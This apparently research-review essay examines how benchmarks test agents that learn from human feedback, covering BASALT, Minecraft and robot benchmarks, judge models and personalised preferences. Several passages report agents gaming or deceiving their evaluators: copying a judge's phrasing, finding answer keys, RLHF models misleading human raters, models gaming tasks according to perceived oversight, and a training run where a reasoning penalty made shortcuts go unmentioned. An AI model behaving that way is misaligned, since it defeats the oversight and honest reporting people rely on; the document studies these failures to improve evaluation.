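score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

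The small weight on successes focuses the search on false approvals, but it also lets a judge that rejects everything score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The team therefore ran the search several times and kept the best result. With the new instructions, robots learned better on a range of simulated tasks, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot.

Someone still has to supply and label the demonstrations. These are human feedback on the task, even though the researchers use them to correct the judge as well as to teach the robot. An automated judge may therefore have to learn what people want, a problem that would otherwise fall to the agent.

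A better judge can hold up through training. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents on computer tasks with four different sources of reward: hand-written rules and three model judges. Their own judge, SeekJudge, first turns the attempt into a written timeline. It then asks questions about one screenshot at a time, because models judge less accurately when they have to look through many screenshots at once. The team used the hand-written rules to measure how the trained agents did on new tasks:

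| Source of reward | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 29.8% |
| Hand-written rules | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 24.1% |

SeekJudge's lead over the rules is nearly three times the standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. In a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, the rules and a model judge disagreed on 71. People checked those 71 without knowing which verdict came from which, and they agreed with the model more often than with the rules.

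Agents rewarded by the hand-written rules did best on the training tasks, but that advantage didn't carry over to new ones. With Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two models trained, they averaged 56% success on the training tasks, compared with 49% for agents rewarded by SeekJudge. On new tasks, the rates were 30% and 32%. The advantage on the training tasks may be partly because the rules were also used to measure success, so those agents were trained and tested on the same criteria.

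Agents can exploit a judge without any change to their weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly revised their own instructions to get a higher score. One improved its score by copying the judge's phrasing, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same. Others found the answer key and reported perfect results. The researchers caught these agents because the tests happened to include a case that no honest agent could pass. A Minecraft benchmark could include such a case deliberately by asking for a cave in a world without one.

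Researchers also optimise against a judge, though more weakly, when they train 20 versions of an agent and keep the one the judge scores highest. Milani and colleagues' plan protects against this because the people who do the final evaluation haven't influenced which version the team chose. A second model would give weaker protection. Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias across model families, so an agent that learns to fool one model may also fool another.

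A judge's agreement with people before training can't show that it will still be valid afterwards. People have to check it again on the trained agent's attempts, particularly those the judge scored highest. A few hundred human verdicts may be enough, far fewer than the attempts the agent made in training. If a benchmark skips this check and uses a public judge for its official score, a team can win by training an agent to get high scores from the judge rather than do the task well, which is what BASALT's designers wanted to prevent.

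## What stays hard once the model already has the skills?

A pretrained agent can fail BASALT's waterfall task in several ways. It may lack a skill, such as aiming a bucket. It may have the skill but pour its water on flat ground because it learned the wrong goal from a limited number of human judgements. Or the judgements may have been wrong, because people approved of attempts that only looked successful.

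These problems need different remedies. An agent that can't aim a bucket would fail even with a perfect reward function. An agent that has learned the wrong goal would probably improve with more judgements of the same kind, but if the judgements are wrong, it would only learn the judges' mistake more thoroughly.

### Four older agents in Minecraft Universe

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents from 2022 and 2023 on tasks from Minecraft Universe (MCU), with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-4o judged how far each attempt got, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of VPT had only imitated people, while the other had gone through reinforcement learning to get diamonds. These are six of the 35 tasks:

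| Task | GROOT | STEVE-1 | VPT, imitation only | VPT, trained for diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Find a village | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mine iron ore | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Make a crafting table from scratch | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Build a snow golem | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Make a waterfall | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

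The waterfall scores are all low, since the judge gives a poor attempt 0.25, and they are hard to interpret. GROOT got a video of the task and STEVE-1 got a written instruction. VPT takes no instructions, so neither version was told to make a waterfall, yet both scored higher than GROOT and STEVE-1. MCU usually supplies the items a task needs, so VPT may have emptied a water bucket simply because players often do.

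Training VPT to get diamonds made it worse at many other tasks. The diamond-trained version scored lower than the imitation-only version on all five navigation tasks, all five combat tasks and four of the five mining tasks. It even did worse at mining diamond ore, scoring 0.15 against the imitation-only version's 0.30. That task normally starts with the ore and a suitable pickaxe provided, but this agent's routine begins with finding a tree. It did better on four of the five crafting tasks, perhaps because it had practised crafting on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

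GROOT's skills also depended on the surroundings. The team set six tasks in a simple version and a harder one, with ten attempts at each, and GROOT's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Most of the drop came from two tasks, fighting skeletons and sleeping in a bed. In the simple bed task, the bed stood right in front of the agent on an open plain. In the harder one, both were inside a house, and GROOT sometimes opened a chest or walked out of the door instead. It could use a bed but couldn't reliably pick one out among other furniture, and its score on the task fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

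### What newer agents can do

Later agents are far more capable. *OpenHA* (2025) introduced a new set of Minecraft tasks because language models had written most of MCU's, which made it hard to guarantee fair and stable success rates. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, used more than 800 of the new tasks to test an agent called CrossHA. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameWAM*, appear to have used the same tasks, although they call them MCU. These are the average success rates:

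| Agent | Year | Mining | Crafting | Combat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 2022 | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| STEVE-1 | 2023 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Game-TARS | 2025 | 50.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| CrossHA | 2025 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 45.1% | 54.6% |
| GameWAM | 2026 | 47.5% | 60.0% | 32.2% | 46.6% |

These figures count completed tasks, so they aren't comparable with the judge's scores for partial progress. VPT's 3.5% understates its skill, because it could succeed only when its default behavior happened to match the task.

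Guo and colleagues trained GameWAM on the recordings released with VPT, along with some scripted practice at using menus. It learned to predict upcoming video frames as well as the player's actions. On a smaller set of tasks, it succeeded 50.7% of the time with frame prediction and 35.7% without it. The recordings evidently already contained some of the skill that VPT lacked, and a better training method could extract it.

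CrossHA used reinforcement learning on 30 tasks, with a reward for success and a small penalty for every word the model produced. The model then succeeded on 68.8% of attempts at those tasks and 49.1% of attempts at tasks it hadn't practised. The drop was much larger for mining, from 70.7% to 40.0%, than for crafting, from 83.7% to 78.8%. The overall success rate of 54.6% looks a little high, since 30 practised tasks out of more than 800 should raise the average only to about 50%.

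General models can now do well in Minecraft without special training for it. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in Minecraft copies of 30 real places, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. Each of the 180 tasks lists 2 to 12 stops for the agent to visit in order, with no building or fighting. The agent can consult a map. It can also write short programs, such as one that turns the player and walks forward for two seconds, which makes the controls easier for it than they were for VPT.

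GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9%. The top two models were much closer in the average share of stops they reached, at 89.0% and 86.1%. Small failure rates compound over long tasks. An agent that reaches each next stop 99% of the time will finish a 12-stop route 89% of the time, but at 97% per stop, that falls to 69%.

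Weaker models often failed to recover from a wrong turn. In a copy of the White House, DeepSeek identified a blocked passage, then spent 142.7 minutes going back through the nearby rooms until it ran out of steps. GPT-6 Astra came through the same doorway, found a way round and reached the room in 2.4 minutes. More information didn't necessarily help. When the researchers drew the planned route on the ground as a green trail, DeepSeek's success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, and the success rate of GLM-5.3-Flash, another open-weight model, didn't change.

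All these tasks have goals that a program can check, such as having an item in the inventory or being within 3.5 blocks of a landmark. Like killing the Ender Dragon, they don't test whether an agent can learn a goal that only people can judge.

### When a rising reward stops meaning better behaviour

Training against a reward model gradually takes an agent away from the behaviour that people have judged. At first, the reward model's scores and the true quality rise together. Eventually, the agent reaches behaviour that nobody has judged, where the reward model can only extrapolate, and training favours the behaviour that it scores too highly. The scores keep rising while the true quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

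Suppose people have compared a few hundred Minecraft houses and usually preferred the ones with more windows. A reward model might learn to give points for windows. Adding two windows to a bare hut improves it, but an agent that keeps adding them ends up with a house made of glass. More comparisons would help, especially if they included some glass houses.

To see where quality starts to fall, researchers need a measure of true quality. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from the gold model's choices, and the researchers optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes their main finding, which is that the gap between the learned and true rewards grows predictably with the amount of optimisation.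 For best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how soon over-optimisation cancels the gain.

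For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about log N − (N − 1)/N. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a d of 1.35 and a true gain of 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, where d is 2.5. With a million answers, d is 3.58 and the gain falls to 1.02, even though the winning answer's score from the learned reward model has kept rising.

A fuzzy task has no gold model, so a team needs new human judgements to see where quality peaks. According to the survey, retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement. A model trained with direct preference optimisation deteriorates similarly when it moves too far from the original model.

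Newer experiments use larger models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. It varies the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tests several formulas for how the results depend on M, including √(log M) and √M. Feedback efficiency depends heavily on which formula is right. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would multiply the gain by about 1.4 if it were proportional to √(log M), and by about 22 if it were proportional to √M.

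*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews how over-optimisation changes with model size. In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models led to higher gold scores. The size of the model being trained made little difference, though the researchers tried only two sizes. In a study of methods that learn directly from preferences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

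In these experiments, the gold model's choices are correct by definition, so the results show the effects of limited feedback but not of mistaken feedback.

### When people approve of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied answering questions about long passages and writing programs, two tasks that have right answers but that people find hard to check in a few minutes. Training on imperfect rewards made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

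Training can make people approve of more of a model's answers without making the model more accurate, and a benchmark based on approval would show this as progress. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and people approve of 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 70%. If training leaves accuracy unchanged but raises approval of wrong answers to 64%, the overall rate rises to about 80%.

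To find the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded only if their answer was correct or their program passed every test. Human approval and the share of wrong answers that people accepted then both rose much less. The imperfect reward therefore caused much of the problem by reinforcing answers that exploited people's weaknesses.

On the questions, the correct reward gave the model no incentive to improve its explanations, so they were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. A benchmark based on approval could rank this model below one that had learned to argue well for wrong answers. On the programming task, however, people became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

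BASALT judges can catch a fault only if it shows in the video. They marked GoUp down for badly placed waterfalls, but a judge who saw one of VPT's fake crafting tables in the inventory might have assumed it was real. Off-screen damage to a village would be just as hard to catch.

Some models also change their behaviour depending on who is checking. *why do models task game* studies models that try to pass a check without doing the intended work. In one test, a model had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds, as measured by a script. How much the study's main model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gamed its tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. If more capable models can better predict what a grader will miss, their failures will be harder to find.

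### A penalty on what the model wrote

Automatic feedback can also reward appearance. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which an automatic penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty did not involve human feedback, and Google did not use the run for any production model.

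Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start of the run there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, roughly quadrupling. Anyone who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

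A comparable run suggests that the penalty was responsible. In that run, Google didn't apply the penalty to the model's written reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout training. A human judge who penalises models for admitting to shortcuts might have the same effect as the penalty, but this run didn't test that.

### What better pretraining changes

Better pretraining clearly makes lack of skill less of a problem, as the gains since VPT show. Not all of those gains come from pretraining, because CrossHA also practised with rewards and the general models had better controls. General models can also improve quickly between versions. Claude Opus 5 completed 50.6% of the *Mine Odyssey* tasks at its highest effort setting, and Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%.

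Pretraining has mixed effects on learning the right goal. It can make a reward model better at filling the gaps between human judgements, because the model starts with some information about houses or good answers. This fits the evidence that larger reward models lead to better results. But a more capable agent is also better at finding the reward's mistakes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites work in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards. The problem may shrink if the reward model and the agent improve together, but it will probably grow if the reward stays fixed while agents improve. Benchmarks are prone to having a fixed reward because their designers like to keep the same judge for years so that scores stay comparable.

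*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reviews one study in which the largest pretrained models were the least truthful, and another in which larger models gave more accurate answers when the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The larger models evidently had the knowledge to answer correctly but needed some indication that people wanted the truth. A short prompt was enough, which suggests that pretraining makes some goals much easier to convey.

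Pretraining helps least with wrong feedback, because it improves the model and not the person checking it. A longer program or a more sophisticated argument takes more time to check, and a more capable model's mistakes can look more plausible. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* lists a study in which models became more accurate with size but not more honest. Larger models were also more susceptible to poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Poisoning is deliberate, so this doesn't show that larger models are more sensitive to judges' honest mistakes, but it is a reason to test whether they are.

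How much a model's persuasiveness matters depends on the task. A program is right or wrong whatever the evaluator thinks, so a persuasive model can lead people away from the correct answer. Whether a Minecraft house suits its village depends largely on what people think when they see it, so human judges are the best available authority on that, though they can still miss a damaged farm behind the house or a door that doesn't open.

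## What do newer benchmarks test that a pretrained model cannot already supply?

In a 2021 online discussion of BASALT, one participant suggested that benchmarks like it could suit very large models, but would probably need a few hundred tasks to show their flexibility. BASALT has four tasks, and the organisers have since published thousands of recordings of people doing them. Later designers have written far more tasks, and some have also built tests around the wishes of particular people, which a model can't get from the web because nobody has posted them there.

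### Thousands of Minecraft tasks

Zheng and colleagues drew MCU's 3,452 basic tasks from the game's wiki, earlier benchmarks, suggestions by experts and language models, and the game's data, which they used to create a crafting task for every item players can craft. They wanted to avoid the faults of MineDojo, an earlier collection that listed building a nether portal twice and included designing a transport system for a city, which is extremely hard even for people.

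A basic task is just a goal, such as mining stone. For each attempt, GPT-4o chooses the landscape, weather, nearby animals and starting items, so the agent may have to mine stone in the rain one time and with a wooden pickaxe the next. GPT-4o then checks its own work for mistakes, such as providing only cows for a sheep hunt, and the game simulator checks that the commands run. If either check finds an error, GPT-4o tries again. For crafting tasks, GPT-4o is instructed to supply more materials than the recipe needs, because language models often get the numbers wrong.

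Researchers can also join basic tasks with "and", "or" and "then", or add a condition such as using bare hands. The 3,452 tasks give almost 6 million pairs, though many would make no sense. Combined tasks were harder for three of the four agents the team tested:

| Agent | 30 basic tasks | 5 combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| STEVE-1 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| VPT, imitation only | 0.38 | 0.19 |
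| VPT, trained for diamonds | 0.33 | 0.34 |

These averages come from the published scores for each task. The paper's own averages for the combined tasks are lower for the first three agents and don't match the individual scores. The diamond-trained VPT probably kept up because it had practised two of the five combined tasks, making a crafting table and mining a diamond from scratch.

GoUp wrote a script to build BASALT's house, but a team can't write one for each of several thousand tasks. Having many tasks still doesn't make an agent learn from people. Most of MCU's goals can each be stated in a sentence, and GPT-4o wrote both the starting conditions and the marking criteria, so a similar model could predict many of those criteria. To test learning from feedback, a task has to depend on information that a person has and the model lacks.

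### People with unusual tastes

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) tests a household robot with forty simulated users whose tastes common sense can't predict. A language model plays each user from a written description and asks the robot to fetch things or put them away. One user might like black coffee best but want herbal tea when drowsy.

In a second test, 20 simulated shoppers ask the agent to choose one of three products or none. Each wrong product has attractive features and one feature that the shopper won't accept.

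Both tests have four phases:

1. The agent starts with no information about the user. It works through a set of requests several times and gets feedback.
2. It handles new requests from the same user without feedback.
3. The user's tastes change, and the agent repeats the first set of requests with feedback.
4. It handles new requests under the new tastes, again without feedback.

Each phase has 30 requests per user in the household test and 45 in the shopping test. The agent can get feedback by asking a question before it acts, or from the user's correction after a mistake. It saves what it learns as short notes, and the underlying model, GPT-4o, doesn't change. To find out which kind of feedback matters, the team compared agents that had one kind, both or neither. These are the success rates in the phases without feedback:

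| Agent | Household, first tastes | Household, new tastes | Shopping, first tastes | Shopping, new tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The agent without memory shows how well the pretrained model does with no feedback about the user. In shopping, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In the household test, its score rose by 12.5 points when the user's tastes changed. The agent was the same, so the new tastes must have been easier to guess. The agent with both kinds of feedback scored about 70% under both sets of tastes, but feedback added 38 points under the first set and only 24 under the second.

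Asking questions wasn't enough when the household users' tastes changed. An agent with a note that the user liked Coke didn't ask again, so it kept bringing Coke and did worse than the agent with no memory. A correction showed it that the note was out of date.

Liang and colleagues also worked out how the number of mistakes should grow in an idealised version of the problem:

expected mistakes ∝ K + γ × T × m^(−k)

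T is the number of requests, γ is the share that are ambiguous, and K is the number of times the user's tastes change. On each ambiguous request, the agent asks k questions, each with m equally likely answers. If 30% of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, the agent asks two questions with three answers each, and the user's tastes change five times, the right-hand side is 5 + 300/9, or about 38. Without questions, it would be 305.

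This assumes that a single correction after each change is enough to correct the agent's behavior. In the household test, agents still got about 30% of new requests wrong after several rounds of feedback. One reason may be that a correction about the morning doesn't show what the user wants in the evening. The simulated users can also say exactly what they want when asked, which real people often can't.

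### What real people wanted from an answer

*Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question has criteria drawn from what the person asking it needed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question, one that met the criteria and one that avoided them, and the reward model has to pick the answer that met them.

On the lifestyle questions, the best model chose correctly 75.9% of the time without any information about the person and 99.1% of the time with that person's criteria. Guessing would give 50%, so general knowledge alone achieved slightly more than half of the improvement over guessing that the model made with the criteria. Personal wishes often overlap with common sense. For example, someone with a problem at work may want advice on talking to their supervisor, which most people would suggest anyway.

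Two details probably made the test easier. Human raters gave the better answers about 4.9 out of 5 for general helpfulness and the others about 4.4, so a model could sometimes choose correctly without considering the person. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the answers.

Information about a person helps only if the model can use it. Reward models generally did worse when the prompt included up to ten of the person's earlier questions. They recovered, and often improved, when a second model first turned that history into a list of likely criteria.

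Differences between people also affect rankings of language models. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The overall ranking did not capture most of these users' preferences. BASALT similarly combines its judges' verdicts, so two houses could get the same score because everyone finds them equally good, or because half the judges strongly prefer one and half the other.

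### Doing the task, and doing it the right way

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) scores task completion and the user's preference separately on 312 simulated robot tasks, such as putting a mug on a table. One user may want the robot to avoid part of the table, and another may want the handle facing outward. A third may want to protect the table, so the robot should choose a coaster. On an ordinary benchmark, which scores only completion, a robot could get 100% even if it left every handle facing the wrong way.

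The team tested vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. These models struggled to follow a preference from the instruction alone, but could learn it from demonstrations. They still had difficulty combining two preferences and handling preferences that conflicted with each other or with the task. Some training methods also made the robot worse at the task when the user had no preference, which a test with only preference tasks would not measure.

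The benchmark includes demonstrations with and without each preference in the same room layout, so researchers can see what the preference changes while the rest of the task stays fixed. But the designers kept only preferences they could write as a sentence and check automatically. An agent doesn't have to infer a preference from a user's past choices.

### Feedback from one setting, behaviour in another

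Language models playing Minecraft with people have failed in some funny ways. One player asked for wood, and the model chopped down the player's tree house. Another asked for help staying safe, and the model tried to surround the player with walls. In an online discussion, one writer proposed using the game to test whether feedback from other settings prevents such failures.

The writer would train an agent only on Minecraft goals that a program can check, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one place. These goals take great skill but no understanding of what people value. The agent would get no feedback on whether its waterfalls were pretty or other players were having fun. It would then play with people, and researchers would see whether those people still enjoyed the game. If people had already rewarded the agent for considerate play in Minecraft,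 its good behaviour there wouldn't show that feedback from another setting, such as chat, had carried over.

A defender of BASALT replied that someone still has to tell the agent what they want, and that AI systems didn't seem good enough to understand this without some training in Minecraft. The defender also disagreed with the writer's view that BASALT was mainly about making agents capable, because learning from human feedback is a central method for getting AI systems to do what people want.

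General models can now play Minecraft from written instructions, so the defender's practical objection is much weaker. A harder problem, also raised in the discussion, is that these models were probably trained on web text about good and bad manners in Minecraft, so a considerate agent might have learned its manners entirely from that text, without any human feedback.

Researchers could check this by training one of two copies of a pretrained model on feedback about chat. They would then give both copies the same Minecraft training and ask each to gather wood beside another player's tree house. If both left the tree house alone, the chat feedback wouldn't explain why. If only the copy trained on chat feedback did, the effect of that feedback probably carried over to Minecraft.

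Existing experiments test narrower kinds of transfer. Li and colleagues found that robots that had learned a preference from demonstrations still had difficulty following it in new layouts and on new tasks. *Personalized RewardBench* trained reward models on comparisons by Chatbot Arena users and tested them on its own questions. Without information about the person asking, these models scored between 49% and 71%. That was no better than the best reward models without this training, so one group's choices evidently did little to help predict what other people would want.

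### Blind tests of robots in ordinary rooms

Robot benchmarks usually fix the tasks and the room so that every policy faces the same test. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities choose both, using the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a server assigned two policies without identifying them. The evaluator set up a scene, wrote an instruction and ran one policy, then restored the scene and ran the other. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, picked a winner and explained why.

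*RoboArena* collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the task used in each comparison, for 4,284 attempts in all. The ranking from pairs matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours *RoboArena* because the full results came from the same tasks and evaluators as the pairs.

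Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. A program that checked only the outcome would have scored these as ties.

Free choice of tasks creates a statistical problem, since a policy may look weak because it happened to get hard tasks. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, dealt with this by estimating each policy's ability and each task's difficulty together:

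P(success) = 1 / [1 + exp(difficulty − ability)]

Two policies with abilities of 1 and 0 succeed 73% and 50% of the time on a task of difficulty 0. On a task of difficulty 4, they succeed only 5% and 2% of the time, so a comparison usually shows two failures. This method counts those failures as evidence that the task is hard, whereas a ranking based only on wins and ties would treat them like two successes. It also uses the evaluator's difficulty rating, from 1 to 10, as a starting estimate.

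Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, in September and October 2026. They tested five VLA models and three general ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. None had trained on the specific tasks. In 901 comparisons between a general model and a VLA model, the general model made more progress in 394 and the VLA model in 265. But no model succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category, such as stacking or opening things. Lack of skill is therefore still a large part of what benchmarks measure in robot control, unlike in much of Minecraft.

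### The same hundred demonstrations for everyone

A second part of *RoboColosseum* comes closer to a test of feedback efficiency. Each of the five VLA models got the same 100 demonstrations per task, with no other data for that task or robot. The team then ran 25 attempts at each of five tasks per robot:

| Model | SO-101 (low-cost arm) | Franka (research arm) | YAM (two arms) |
|---|---|---|---|
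| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% |

No model completed any task on a fourth robot, a walking humanoid. The models still met 13% to 23% of the criteria for partial progress, so the benchmark can show some differences between them on this robot.

The best model before training on the tasks was often not the best afterwards. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five models in the open comparisons but first after training on the demonstrations, while G0.5 fell from second place to last. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the two rankings used different tasks and different starting versions of the models. Still, the result is consistent with VPT and OLMo 2, where scores before training were also a poor guide to scores afterwards.

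Fixing the number of demonstrations at 100 makes this a fair test of which model to buy or download for someone who has that many. It doesn't show which training method uses them best, because the models also differ in their pretraining and each developer used its own fine-tuning recipe. The team tested only this number of demonstrations, so the models might rank differently with ten.

### Moving the comparisons into simulation

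Physical tests are slow, so other teams have moved them into simulation. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), people watch videos of two policies attempting the same task from identical starting conditions, and say which did better and why. The researchers found that requiring a written reason made the judgements more accurate.

*MESA* (2026) scores robot policies by their success rate in simulation, and its ranking broadly agrees with *RoboArena*'s ratings from real robots. But the policies in the two rankings had the same model designs and different training data. Policies trained on real robots and run directly in the simulator succeeded too rarely to be ranked. The agreement is therefore some evidence about which designs are better, but not about how well a particular trained policy will work on a robot.

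### What a result should now state

In 2021, BASALT's organisers didn't plan to require researchers to report how much feedback they used. One organiser said readers could work out the amount from any paper detailed enough to reproduce. The organiser expected someone to try a GPT-like model on BASALT, but only as a single project. The reporting rules were meant for the many small projects that people would want to compare. A year later, every team in the contest could start from VPT, so small projects were now building on the work of a large one.

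A score for a pretrained agent now needs more information beside it:

| What to report | Why it matters | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The model may have seen the task before | Atreya and colleagues planned a separate leaderboard for policies trained only on public data |
| Score from a prompt alone | Shows what the model can do before any feedback on the task | Liang and colleagues included an agent with no memory of the user |
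| Number and type of labels | A demonstration and a comparison convey different things | Nguyen and colleagues gave every model 100 demonstrations per task |
| Hours of human work | One label can take a second or five minutes | BASALT's rules allowed ten hours of live feedback |
| Judge | People and models make different mistakes | Atreya and colleagues used people who didn't know which policy they were judging |

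None of these benchmarks requires all five. *RoboColosseum* has the strictest rules on labels, because it publishes a fixed set of demonstrations, but it doesn't restrict what a model was trained on beforehand. Liang and colleagues report how often an agent received feedback, but they count a request with one question the same as a request with three.

The count of labels should include all the work people did for the task, even if it didn't train the agent directly, such as labelling images for GoUp's detectors in 2022. GoUp would also have to report how long the labelling took and how well VPT did before anyone trained it on the tasks, neither of which the contest required.
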